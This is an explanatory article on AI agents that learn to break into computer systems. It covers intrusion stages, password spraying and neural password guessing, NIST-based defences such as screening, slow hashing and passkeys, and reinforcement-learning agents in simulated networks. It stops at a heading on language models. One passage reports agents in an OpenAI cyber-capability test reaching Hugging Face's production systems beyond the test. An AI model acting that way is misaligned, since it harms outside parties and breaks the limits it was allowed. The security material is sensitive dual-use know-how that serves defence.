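# AI agents that learn to break into computer systems: misuse risk and defence

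## What is a learning-based offensive cyber agent?

An offensive cyber agent is software that chooses and carries out the steps of a computer intrusion by itself, adjusting to the results. It is learning-based if its way of choosing comes at least partly from training, on example data or by trial and error, rather than entirely from rules a programmer wrote in advance. Intruders have automated parts of their work for decades, for example by using scanners to search the internet for exposed machines and programs to try lists of likely passwords. Newer systems also make some of the decisions that human intruders used to make, such as what to try next and whether to retry a failed attempt. Security staff build and use such systems too. Microsoft's yearly threat review (2026) described AI as speeding up discovery, adaptation and automation in both attack and defence.

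### The stages of an intrusion

Most break-ins go through the same few stages. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a simple model with four stages. In the *survey* stage, the attacker looks for openings by finding out which machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run, and who works at the target and in what role. An attacker with no particular victim in mind may scan large parts of the internet for any machine with a given weakness. In the *delivery* stage, the attacker reaches a point where the weakness can be used, such as a login page or an employee's inbox. In the *breach* stage, the attacker uses the weakness to gain unauthorised access. The *affect* stage covers everything after that.

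The first machine an intruder reaches rarely holds what they came for, so they survey the network again from inside, where they can see machines that weren't visible from the internet, and take over more accounts and machines. The NCSC calls an administrator's account the attacker's "Holy Grail", because controlling one lets the intruder install scanning tools inside the network and seize further systems. The intruder may then copy confidential files, create payments, wipe computers or encrypt them for ransom. A long intrusion therefore involves many small decisions, most of which depend on earlier ones.

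An intruder usually needs either a working login or a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploited before a fix existed. Zero-days are expensive (the NCSC wrote in 2016 of prices in the hundreds of thousands of pounds), but once a secret technique becomes known, others turn it into reusable tools, sometimes within days. Anyone who has not installed the fix then faces a cheap and widely available attack.

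Whether attackers more often get in through vulnerabilities or stolen credentials depends on whose break-ins one counts. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, attackers first got in through a vulnerability in 31% of cases and through credential abuse in 13%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) noted that stolen credentials had lost the top spot for the first time in the report's 19 years. Some of the fall in credential abuse comes from a change in how breaches are classified. Security Point Break (2026) pointed out that Verizon had begun to count pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, as a separate category. That change would not by itself explain why vulnerabilities rose from 20% to 31%.

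The ranking is reversed among access brokers, criminals who break into organisations and sell the access to others. They got in by attacking credentials 80% of the time and by exploiting vulnerabilities 17% of the time, according to figures from the intelligence firm Intel 471 published by Microsoft (2025).

Describing only two ways in also leaves out the people who work at the target. In Verizon's data, 16% of breaches began with phishing, the use of deceptive messages, which is more than began with credential abuse. Attackers often use phishing to get a password or to get malicious software running, so it is partly a route to the other two.

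### Guessing a login

Credential guessing means trying passwords or other login secrets against an account. Brute force, in the narrow sense, means trying every combination, or a very long list, until one works. MITRE's *Brute Force* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, defines password spraying as trying one common password, or a handful, on many different accounts. Credential stuffing means taking pairs of usernames and passwords leaked from one website and trying them on another, which works because people reuse passwords. MITRE classifies all of these as brute force, which is one reason the term causes confusion.

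Plain brute force against a live login page (online guessing) is a poor method. A password of eight random lower-case letters is one of 26<sup>8</sup>, or about 209 billion, possibilities. Each guess is a separate request to the target's server, where each failure can leave a record, and the operator can stop accepting guesses. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US standards institute NIST, allows at most 100 consecutive failures on an account before the operator must disable that means of logging in. A hundred guesses have about a one in two billion chance of finding the eight-letter password, and a one in 10,000 chance of finding a six-digit code. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a lucky guess against the trouble of restoring access for people who lock themselves out. Defenders often react sooner. According to Microsoft, trying many passwords on one username in close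 succession brings a temporary lockout and is easy to detect.

Spraying avoids the cap because the cap applies to each account separately. Suppose one employee in 500 uses a particular bad password. A single guess at each of 5,000 accounts would then find about ten working logins, and no account would show more than one failure. Stuffing has better odds per guess where people reuse passwords, but many leaked pairs no longer work, so it can also cause a burst of failures and lockouts. In real campaigns, attackers combine the methods. Microsoft found that 85% of the usernames attackers had sprayed were in a database of known leaks.

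Spraying and brute force made up more than 97% of the identity attacks that Microsoft recorded between April and June 2025. This is consistent with Verizon's 13% because Microsoft counted attacks, while Verizon counted breaches, where somebody had already got in. Microsoft says spraying has a low success rate per attempt.

In offline guessing, the attacker has stolen a file of passwords and tests guesses on their own computers, where no operator can cap or log them. The file normally holds hashes, scrambled versions that are easy to compute from a password but hard to reverse, so the attacker hashes each guess and looks for a match. At a billion guesses a second, trying all of the 209 billion combinations takes three and a half minutes, but at a thousand a second it takes more than six years. For this reason, NIST requires operators to use hashing schemes that make each guess take more computation.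 Because the attacker must steal the file first, offline guessing often happens in the middle of an intrusion. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group tied to MITRE, notes that brute force can occur at various points during a breach.

### What "adaptive" means

A fixed script performs the same steps whatever happens. An ordinary vulnerability scanner is nearly a fixed script. It compares the information it collects from each machine with a list of known weaknesses and prints the matches. It may contain branches, such as running web tests if it finds a web server, but a programmer wrote every branch. A system is adaptive to the extent that its next attempt depends on the result of the last one.

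How much this helps depends on the feedback. Suppose someone picks a number between 1 and 1,000. A script that counts upwards needs about 500 guesses on average. If the player is told "higher" or "lower" after each wrong guess, they can halve the range every time and need at most ten guesses. If they are told only "wrong", halving doesn't work, and they can beat the script only by knowing which numbers people tend to pick.

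A login page is mostly like the game with the bare reply, since a failed password rules out that password but gives almost no information about the others. The inside of a network is closer to the game with hints, because error messages, version numbers and file listings narrow down what is worth trying. Adaptiveness should therefore matter far more for exploring a network than for guessing a single login.

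Adapting and learning are separate properties. A hand-written script with enough branches can adapt without having learned anything. A password model can learn from millions of examples and then produce a list whose order stays the same regardless of the login page's responses. A learning-based agent usually adapts during an attack without learning further. Its training is typically over and its parameters stay fixed, but it uses the result of each step to choose the next. Present systems therefore mostly don't improve with each break-in, although their developers can train a successor on the records.

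### Three kinds of learning system

Statistical models of passwords are the narrowest of these systems. Older guessing programs use a word list and hand-written rules, such as adding a year to the end of a word. A statistical model trains on passwords exposed in earlier breaches, estimates how likely people are to choose a given string, and lists guesses from most to least likely. Learning changes the order of the guesses but not how many a login page allows. The model takes no steps inside a network, so an agent might use it as a component, but it is not itself an agent.

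An agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses its own steps. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a system becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned reward. In intrusion research, the setting is usually a simulated network. The agent picks from a menu of actions, such as scanning a machine or trying an exploit on it. The simulator returns what the agent would now observe and a score, which might give points for each new machine under the agent's control, minus a small penalty for every step. Over many runs, the agent's policy, which is its rule for turning observations into a next action, shifts towards sequences that scored well. The agent therefore learns the order of steps, which the author would decide in a scripted attack, but people still write the menu and the scoring rule. A policy that does well on one network layout may do badly on another.

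A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it acts, reads the result and acts again. It doesn't have to be trained on the target network or given a list of possible actions. The model has general knowledge of software from its training, and it can write a new command or program when no existing tool fits. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, notes that, unlike a model that only produces text, these agents can operate tools such as scanners and browsers, plan over many steps with memory and retries, and take actions that affect real systems. A language-model agent can also use other kinds of system, such as an ordinary scanner or a password model, as tools.

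An early experiment compared a language-model agent with scanners. Researchers gave the agent public descriptions of known vulnerabilities, and Koch reports that it exploited a substantial portion of a small set, while the scanners did not. The agent's success depended heavily on the descriptions. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) gives success rates for the model, OpenAI's GPT-4, of 87% with the description and 7% without it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures don't show how well current agents perform, but they do illustrate how the tools differ. A scanner can check only for what someone has coded into it, whereas a language model can turn a paragraph of English into an attack to try.

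That flexibility makes a language-model agent less predictable than a scanner. A scanner run twice on an unchanged machine should give the same result, and its author can say beforehand what it will do. Two runs of the agent may take quite different paths, and one may spend most of its time on an error message the agent misread.

### Penetration testing

Many organisations pay people to break into their systems, a practice called penetration testing. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines it as trying to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Under the CHECK scheme, companies that the NCSC has assured carry out these tests for government departments, other public bodies and critical national infrastructure. The testers have the owner's authorisation, normally with limits on what they may touch, and they give the owner a list of weaknesses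 to fix.

Authorisation is an agreement between people, so a program that detects an unpatched server works just as well for someone without a contract. Developers can't easily make a weaker version for testers only, because a test that falls short of what an intruder can do will miss what an intruder would find. This problem predates AI agents. In 2016 the NCSC listed scanners designed for penetration testers among the off-the-shelf tools that attackers use, and it observed that attackers of all skill levels frequently turn to such tools first. A learning-based agent can also be used for either testing or intrusion, but it has more of the tester's or intruder's skill built in.

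### Capability, misuse and harm

Capability is what a system can do in a test. Siddik calls a model "cyber-capable" if it can perform offensive security tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, when set up as an agent. The term does not describe the model's intent, its deployment or any damage. Siddik also warns that scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks differ in their tasks, the tools agents get and what counts as success. Even taken together, Siddik adds, benchmarks do not estimate real-world risk. This is partly because a test network may have no one watching it, and a failed attempt there may have no consequences for the agent.

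Misuse begins when someone directs a system at a victim. It needs a person with a motive and access to the system, but it may need very little capability, since even a simple script can log in with an unchanged default password. Harm is the effect on the victim, and there may be none, since most sprayed passwords end in a failed login. Verizon separates incidents, which compromise the secrecy, integrity or availability of information, from breaches, in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party. Its 2026 report covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches. The severity of a breach depends partly on how the victim responds. Ransomware was involved in 48% of those breaches, and 69% of the ransomware victims did not pay.

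Agents can also cause harm without being misused. Siddik reviews a July 2026 case in which agents in an OpenAI test of cyber capability reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were pursuing the test's objective, and no outside attacker had directed them at the company.

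## How does machine learning change password guessing, and what limits it?

Machine learning mainly changes the order of guesses, so its value depends on how many guesses an attacker can make. Most of the published gains appear at high guess counts, which are possible against a stolen password file but not at a login page.

### Why passwords are predictable

People choose passwords they can remember, so some are more likely than others and it helps to guess those first. If everyone picked eight lower-case letters at random, all 209 billion possibilities would be equally likely and no order of guessing would beat any other. *A Survey on Password Guessing* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), which reviews research from 1979 to 2022, reports that people usually build passwords from familiar words, names, birth dates and keyboard patterns, and often reuse them across services. Rules that demand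 a mixture of character types help less than one might hope, because people satisfy them in the same few ways, such as putting the capital letter first and the digits last, or changing "password" to "p4s5w0rd".

These habits are clear in leaked data. Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025), in *MAYA*, analysed eight leaks from services in several countries and found that passwords like "123456" were among the ten most common in almost all of them. Nearly half of all passwords ended in a digit. A small set of passwords was very common, and most of the rest were rare.

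Guessers exploited such habits long before neural networks. Tran and colleagues trace the research back to 1979, when Morris and Thompson described guessing hashed passwords by trying dictionary words with simple alterations. Later methods learned from data. A Markov model estimates the next character of a password from the few characters before it. A template method counts how often each structure occurs, such as six letters followed by two digits, and fills the structures with common pieces. The useful comparison for neural networks is therefore with these older methods.

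### How a model ranks candidates

Many neural password models calculate a password's probability one character at a time (Pasquini, Ateniese and Troncoso, 2023, *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines*). To score the password "bad", such a model estimates the chance that a password starts with "b", then the chance that "a" follows "b", that "d" follows "ba", and that the password ends there. It multiplies these to get the probability of the whole password. For example, if the four chances were 4%, 20%, 1% and 5%, the probability would be four in a million.

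A password's place in the resulting order, from most to least likely, is its guess number. A low guess number means a weak password.

A machine learning model can assign a reasonable probability to a password missing from its training data, which a simple count of leaked passwords cannot do. Counting is already enough for the most common passwords, so learning should help most with passwords that are too rare to count but still follow human habits.

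### The 2016 model and the strength meter

The first influential neural password guesser was built for defence. In *Fast, Lean, and Accurate*, Melicher, Ur and colleagues (2016) aimed to tell people how well a new password would resist guessing. They used a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one element at a time and retains information about earlier ones. It predicted each character from up to ten preceding characters, while the best Markov models typically used five.

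The team compared the network with older methods on five sets of passwords. For passwords of at least eight characters with upper-case letters, lower-case letters, digits and symbols, the network would find 70% within 10<sup>15</sup> guesses, against 57% for the next best method. It generally took the lead at around 10 billion guesses. It lost to other methods in one case, when the team used a larger collection of training passwords that seemed a poor match for the test set.

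The team estimated the 70% figure rather than generating all 10<sup>15</sup> guesses. They drew a sample of passwords from the model and used their probabilities to estimate where each test password would come in the order of guesses. Generating 10 billion guesses would have taken about 16 days on one graphics card with their unoptimised code. At that speed, 10<sup>15</sup> guesses would take more than 4,000 years. An attacker could use better code and many faster machines, but the 70% is better read as a measure of how weak the passwords are than as a forecast of an attack.

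For defensive use, Melicher and colleagues compressed a small version of the network to well under a megabyte so that it could run inside a web page as a strength meter, which scores a password while the user types it, without sending the password anywhere. Many older meters only count characters and character types, so they overrate predictable passwords that are long enough and mix character types.

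Of 3,062 test passwords, the neural meter rated 164 as harder to guess than they were, compared with 984 for Yahoo's meter. The closest competitor was *zxcvbn*, a hand-built estimator (Wheeler, 2016), with 270. The comparison may slightly favour the neural meter, because the team defined true difficulty as the fewest guesses needed by any of five methods, one of which was the neural network.

### PassGAN

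*PassGAN* (Hitaj and Ateniese, 2017) used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One network produces strings, and the other learns to distinguish them from real leaked passwords. As training proceeds, the generated strings come to resemble real passwords. This design does not give each password an explicit probability, so it has no direct way to put the most likely guesses first.

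In an extended version of the work, PassGAN matched 34% (about 676,000) of the nearly two million test passwords that were absent from its training data, but it needed many more guesses than the other tools. Combined with an older tool based on hand-written rules, it found 51–73% more passwords than that tool found alone. *On Deep Learning in Password Guessing, a Survey* (Yu, 2022) misreports this relative gain as the share of passwords matched, which makes PassGAN seem far more powerful than it was.

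Hitaj and Ateniese argued that the extra guesses don't matter much in practice, because a cheap disk can hold a trillion of them. This argument is reasonable for an attacker with a stolen password file, but not for one guessing at a login page.

### How much does learning add?

Corrias and colleagues rebuilt six neural models under the same conditions and allowed each up to 500 million guesses. The 2016 network still performed best on average. On one large leak, it guessed 60% of the test passwords while PassGAN guessed 12%, although Hitaj and Ateniese had reported that the two performed about equally well.

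Older methods were also competitive with neural networks. On the two hardest leaks, the template method came within a few percentage points of the 2016 network. On the smaller leaks, one rule-based tool beat every neural model except the 2016 one. Combining several models found more passwords than the best single model, which suggests that they learn partly different password patterns.

A model's success also depends on whose passwords it learned from. The 2016 network, trained on a leak from an English-language gaming service, guessed 60% of held-out passwords from that service, but only 30% of those from a Russian mail provider and 19% of those from a Chinese shopping site. Attackers rarely have a large sample of passwords from the service they are attacking, so same-site results probably overstate the threat. Pasquini and colleagues have since built a model that adjusts to a community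 of users without seeing any of their passwords, which may narrow the gap.

The benefit of machine learning can depend on the number of guesses. Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026), in *PassGPT+*, took GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, and trained it further on passwords. At 100,000 guesses, it found 0.085% of the test passwords, while a rule-based tool found 0.092%. The learned model led by 0.78% to 0.69% at a million guesses and by 5.66% to 4.65% at ten million. At 100 million, it found 22.5%, compared with 19.4% for an earlier neural model trained only on passwords. Anand and colleagues credit this last gain to GPT-2's knowledge of language. But their model was also larger and went through its training data three times instead of once, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

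Anand and colleagues removed every test password that also appeared in the training data and counted each remaining one once, so these percentages are shares of distinct passwords, not of accounts. This fairly tests whether a model can produce new guesses, but it leaves out most of the common passwords that an attacker would try first.

General-purpose language models without password training did badly in one test of password guessing. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave three open-weight models invented user profiles and allowed ten guesses at each password. The best model succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 17–31% for older methods. This is weak evidence about current systems because the models had only around a billion parameters or fewer, and nobody had chosen the passwords for a real account.

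### Online and offline guessing

NIST caps consecutive failed attempts at a login page at 100, whereas hand-written rules still matched the learned model at 100,000 guesses. The count normally resets when the owner logs in successfully, so an attacker can make more than 100 guesses in total. Yu cites an estimate that a secure password should survive a million online guesses. Even at a million, the learned model led by only 0.09 percentage points in the 2026 comparison.

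Offline guessing has no such limit, so a better guessing order can expose many more passwords. Melicher and colleagues list three situations that allow large-scale guessing: a service fails to limit attempts, a thief takes a file of hashed passwords, or a password protects an encryption key, as with an encrypted disk or a password manager's backup. For an offensive cyber agent, a learned password model is thus more useful against a stolen file of hashed passwords than at a login page that limits attempts.

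Password strength makes no difference at all when the victim types the password into a fake page or when malicious software records their keystrokes.

### How many accounts fall within k guesses?

A defender wants to know how many accounts a guesser would open, and a match rate on rare passwords does not answer that. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the share of users who have the i-th commonest password. If someone tries the k commonest passwords on every account, the share of accounts that fall is

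λ(k) = p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + ... + p<sub>k</sub>.

No other list of k guesses does better, so λ(k) is the upper limit for any guesser who tries the same list on everyone, however good their model. A guesser who knows a particular user's old passwords or birthday can exceed that limit.

Consider an invented service with a million accounts. The commonest password belongs to 0.5% of users, the second commonest to half as many, the third to a third as many, and so on for the first few thousand. Corrias and colleagues found that real leaks have roughly this shape. Ten guesses per account then open

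λ(10) = 0.5% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10) ≈ 1.46%,

or about 14,600 accounts.

Now suppose the service bans the 1,000 most common passwords, and the approximately 37,400 users who must choose new ones do so in the same proportions as everyone else. The guesser must start with the former 1,001st password, which only about five people share. Finally, suppose that 90% of users, spread evenly across strong and weak passwords, have a second factor that the guesser can't get past. The table gives the number of accounts the guesser gets into.

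| Guesses per account | No other defence | Ban on the 1,000 commonest passwords | Ban plus second factor for 90% of users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 14,600 | 50 | 5 |
| 100 | 25,900 | 500 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 37,400 | 3,600 | 360 |

Without the ban on common passwords, cutting the limit from 100 guesses to 10 protects fewer than half of the exposed accounts, because the first ten guesses break into most of them. Keeping the limit at 100 and adding the ban protects 98% of them. The passwords that remain after the ban are almost equally rare, so allowing a tenth as many guesses then reduces the number of compromised accounts nearly tenfold.

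Real users would probably do worse than this. If one in ten of the 37,400 displaced users chose from the same hundred easy variants, a hundred guesses per account would open at least 3,700 accounts instead of 500. People who choose weak passwords may also be less likely to turn on a second factor. But a hundred guesses at each of a million accounts means up to 100 million login requests, which a service that monitors its overall traffic should notice.

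### What each defence stops

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover these defences in the fourth revision of SP 800-63B, the volume on authentication. It gives requirements and recommendations but no estimate of how many break-ins each one prevents.

A limit on failed login attempts caps k, the number of guesses an attacker can make against each account, but it also lets anyone lock an owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. NIST therefore suggests slowing guessing before the limit is reached, with measures such as waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour and checks that the visitor is not a bot.

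Screening removes the passwords that a guesser would try first. NIST requires services to check each new password against a list of common, expected and previously leaked ones. The list should cover what an attacker is likely to try before reaching the attempt limit, and NIST advises that making it much longer adds little. NIST also forbids services from requiring a mixture of character types or routine password changes, though they must force a change if there is evidence that the password is compromised.

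NIST relies on length instead, with a minimum of 15 characters if the password is the only factor and eight if there is another. Results from Melicher and colleagues support this choice. Their network would find 70% of the shorter passwords with four character types within 10<sup>15</sup> guesses, while a smaller version would find 22% of passwords of about sixteen characters or more. The larger network might have found more of the long ones, but the gap is wide. Corrias and colleagues saw diminishing returns from length, but they raised the *maximum* length in their test sets, so each set still included the short passwords.

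Learned models can also help screen passwords. A Carnegie Mellon team tested a neural strength meter on recruited users and concluded that it could enforce a minimum strength without large lists or complicated composition rules, according to Dark Reading's *Neural Networks Help Users Pick More-Secure Passwords* (2020).

Slow hashing makes each offline guess take longer. NIST also requires a salt, a value that the service stores with each password and mixes in before hashing. With different salts, two people with the same password have different hashes, so a thief must repeat every guess for every account. Trying a million passwords on each of a million accounts requires a trillion computations, which take about 17 minutes at a billion a second or almost 32 years at a thousand a second.

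A thief can still guess common passwords quickly, since a hundred guesses per account takes only 28 hours at the slower rate. Slow hashing therefore needs to be combined with screening that rejects common passwords. Together they push the thief back towards guess counts at which a learned model has little advantage. NIST also recommends an extra step that uses a secret key stored apart from the password file. Without that key, guessing passwords from the file is impractical.

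Multi-factor authentication stops a correctly guessed password from opening an account by itself, and it works equally well against credential stuffing. But its common forms are still vulnerable to phishing. A fake login page can ask for both the password and the one-time code, then pass them to the real site before the code expires. Attackers also send repeated approval requests to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one to make them stop. NIST has responded by requiring users to transfer a code between the phone and the login session, because people may approve a prompt without checking it.

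A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's device holds the private key and uses it to sign a fresh challenge from the site, which stores only the matching public key. Since nobody chooses the key, a model has no human habits to learn, and a thief who copies the site's records gets no passwords to guess. The key also works only for the web address it belongs to, so a fake page can't obtain a signature that the real site would accept. NIST requires services at its middle level of assurance to offer at least one phishing-resistant method, and it requires federal agencies to make their own staff use one.

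Passkeys that are copied between a user's devices depend on the security of the cloud account that stores the copies. NIST accepts them at its middle level of authentication assurance but not at its highest. If a service keeps passwords as a fallback, attackers can still try to guess them.

### Stolen passwords and stolen sessions

Someone who has the right password needs only one attempt, so attempt limits, long passwords and slow hashing don't stop them. Screening new passwords against a list of leaked ones helps only if the password was on the list when the user chose it. A second factor still blocks a thief who has only the password, and an account that accepts only a passkey has no password to steal.

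Session theft bypasses all of these defences because it happens after the login. When a user logs in, the site gives their browser a session cookie, a temporary secret that saves them from logging in again on every page. If malicious software copies the cookie, an intruder may be able to present it from another computer, and the site will treat them as the user, whether the user logged in with a password or a passkey.

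Session time limits reduce how long a stolen cookie stays useful. For its middle assurance level, NIST recommends a fresh login at least every 24 hours and after an hour of inactivity. For the highest level, it recommends one at least every 12 hours and after 15 minutes of inactivity. A service can also watch for sudden changes of location or device during a session. Some newer systems tie the session to a key on the user's device, so a copied cookie won't work on another device. An intruder who controls the user's device can still act through the open session.

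## What did reinforcement learning achieve in simulated networks?

Since 2018, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train agents that find efficient routes through small simulated networks. The agents have done much worse on large or unfamiliar networks, and there is little evidence that their skills carry over to real ones.

### How an agent learns from reward

A reinforcement-learning task has *states*, the situations an agent can be in, and *actions*, the things it can do in each state. The goal of training is to find a *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much *reward* as possible over a whole run, called an episode. An action that earns nothing now can therefore still be the best choice if it leads to enough reward later.

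Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. After each step, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max<sub>x</sub> Q(s′, x) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the "max" term is the highest estimate for any action x available there. The step size α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate moves. The discount γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

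Suppose a walker reaches a fork. Turning left leads to a bench, which is worth 3 points and ends the walk. Turning right leads to a gate, which is worth nothing, but going through the gate leads to a view worth 10 points. All estimates start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

On the first walk to the view, turning right earns nothing, so its estimate stays at 0. Going through the gate earns 10, so that estimate rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. On the second walk, some of this value passes back to the fork. The estimate for turning right becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25, and the estimate for the gate rises to 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5. On the third walk, the estimate for turning right rises to 2.25 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25) = 4.5. With more walks, this estimate approaches 9, three times the value of the bench.

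If the walker had tried the bench first, the estimate for the bench would be 1.5 while the estimate for turning right was still 0. A walker who always took the action with the highest estimate would then go to the bench every time and never find the view. The agent therefore has to balance exploration (trying actions whose value it doesn't know) against exploitation (repeating what has worked, not exploiting a vulnerability). A common solution is to choose some actions at random, many at first and fewer as training goes on.

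Basic Q-learning stores its estimates in a table. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can also produce estimates for states the agent has never encountered.

### The first network simulator

In simulated penetration testing, the state usually describes the network and the agent's access to it, and most of the reward comes from reaching valuable machines. Earlier automated planners needed a model of what each exploit would do. In *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, Schwartz (2018) argued that software changes too quickly to keep such a model up to date. Q-learning doesn't need one, because it learns from the results of its own actions. But it needs so many results that Schwartz had to build a simulator, and anyone who builds a simulator still has to model the exploits by deciding how often each one works.

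Schwartz tested two table-based versions of Q-learning and one deep version on three invented layouts of 16 machines. Each agent trained for two minutes on a laptop. All three methods found near-optimal routes to the valuable machines. In repeated tests, the deep version succeeded every time and the table-based versions succeeded in 90–100% of runs. Training mostly improved efficiency, since an agent acting at random also succeeded in 40%, 53% and 97% of runs on the three layouts, because it had 500 steps to find a route by chance.

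With training still limited to two minutes, the performance of the deep version and one table-based version fell rapidly on networks of more than 18 machines. The other table-based version held up to 33 machines but did worse than random at 43. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of machines. Even if states differed only in which machines the agent controlled, 16 machines would allow 65,536 combinations and 43 almost nine trillion. Schwartz expected longer training to help, at least up to a point.

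### Learning with and without prior knowledge

*Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Zennaro and Erdődi, 2020) studied how much an agent can learn without prior knowledge. In a capture-the-flag challenge, players look for a weakness in a practice system and use it to reach a hidden "flag", which proves they succeeded.

The best strategy in the simplest task was to find where the weakness was and then use it. A person who knew what the actions meant would see this at once, but the agent didn't have that information and took about 200 episodes to learn the strategy.

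Zennaro and Erdődi then let a simulated defender move the weakness whenever it detected the agent searching. When the defender was certain to detect a search, searching gave the agent no useful information, so it could only guess. Reinforcement learning depends on regularities in the agent's surroundings, so the agent can learn little if a defender removes them.

On a harder task, some agents first received recorded examples of successful attacks. An agent with 100 examples and 100 episodes of practice did as well as one that had practised for almost 2,000 episodes without examples. An agent with 500 examples matched one that had practised for 100,000 episodes without them. However, someone must produce the examples, and they make the agent less likely to discover a strategy that people would not use. Zennaro and Erdődi concluded that, in practice, agents would probably need some prior knowledge,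 and that the useful question was how much to supply.

### Three algorithms and 72 variants

An agent trained and tested on the same network can memorise the answer. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) notes that testing on the training network is still the most common kind of evaluation in the field. In early trials for *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024), Becker, Reti and colleagues found that agents learned to skip the scanning stage because they had memorised where everything was.

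The team therefore made 24 variants of each of three small scenarios, changing only the order of the machines, which is like giving the same machines new addresses. The team compared table-based Q-learning, deep Q-learning and A3C, a method that trains several copies of an agent in parallel and pools what they learn.

Table-based Q-learning solved all 24 variants of one scenario but only 14 and 16 of the 24 in the other two. Deep Q-learning, which had been Schwartz's most reliable method on fixed layouts, could learn one variant but not two at once. The team tried 384 configurations of it without success. Only A3C produced a single agent that solved all 72 variants, after 200 million training steps.

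Becker and colleagues report that A3C also needed fewer actions than an existing program that follows a hand-written decision tree. This is true of the A3C agents that were each trained on one scenario, although in one scenario the difference was tiny (17.4 actions against 17.5). The agent trained on all 72 variants needed more actions than the decision tree in that scenario (22.3), but fewer in the other two.

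Generalisation was limited even between near-identical networks. In one scenario, the agent had to train on 20 of the 24 variants before it could solve the remaining four.

### Hidden information and larger networks

A real intruder knows only what they have discovered so far, but most studies gave the agent a complete view of the simulated network. *A Layered Reference Model for Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Cody, 2022) listed 12 studies, 11 of which did this.

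In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) trained agents on simulated networks that they could only partly observe. Each episode used a newly generated network of five to eight machines, and the agents had to find out what was on it. They learned up to four times faster when given a record of their past observations. This simple record also worked better than more elaborate neural networks with built-in memory.

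More computing power has made larger experiments possible. In *NASimJax*, Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Schwartz's simulator to run up to 80 times faster and trained agents for a billion steps on networks of up to 40 machines. At that size, two standard algorithms solved only about 37% and 15% of the test networks, and the team wrote that neither algorithm had learned a meaningful policy.

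The agents did considerably better when they had a memory and practised more on networks where they still had the most to learn. The best method solved about 72% of 40-machine networks in one demanding test, and more than 90% of 26-machine networks. The agents had not trained on these networks, so this is progress on generalisation. But the simulator guaranteed that every network had a solution, and no defender tried to stop the agents.

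### Why simulated skill transfers poorly

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than a real network can provide. Simon and colleagues measured a top speed of about four million steps a second for their 2026 simulator, enough to run a billion steps in around four minutes. A billion steps would take almost 32 years on a real network at one step a second, and many of the agent's mistakes would disrupt somebody's work. Virtual machines running real software are a safer compromise, but resetting them for every episode is slow.

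Simulators are fast because they leave out details of real networks. Becker and colleagues say their agents trained in "a perfect world", without crashes, timeouts, connection problems or defences. A programmer might set a simulated exploit to succeed 80% of the time, but a real exploit may fail because the target runs a slightly different version of the software. *PentestChain* (2026) calls the gap between simulation and reality the recurring weakness of this approach, because a trained agent rarely copes with the exact messages that real machines and tools return.

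A more realistic simulator would close only part of this gap. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 25 experts, distinguishes two sources of error. One is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including how its users and attackers behave. The other is how designers turn continuous, disorderly activity into turns, observations, actions and scores. The paper is about defence, but attacking agents depend on the same design choices.

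The number of possible actions adds to the difficulty. In the 40-machine networks of *NASimJax*, an agent had up to 640 actions, which allowed around 10<sup>28</sup> possible sequences of ten. A human tester can type any command. Researchers can shrink the problem by splitting decisions between several agents or blocking pointless actions. Cody lists simulated studies with 900 and 1,024 machines, but both gave the agent a full view of the network.

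Even moving a policy between simulators is hard. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained a policy that won 99.1% of episodes in its original simulator. It won 47.4% in a second, fairly similar simulator, even after the team translated the observations and actions by hand. Another policy, transferred without that translation, won 13.5%, but it had also been weak in its original simulator.

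In a third, very different simulator, hand translation alone gave no wins. The team then trained a neural network to make observations from the two simulators look alike, and the transferred policy won all 20 test episodes. This shows that transfer is possible with enough work, at least on one simple network. For virtual machines running real software, Saika and colleagues compared how often transferred policies and a policy built for that setting chose each type of action. The frequencies were similar, but an agent can choose a similar mix of actions and still fail. The team did not show successful attacks on these machines and calls direct use on them an open challenge.

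### How far language models help

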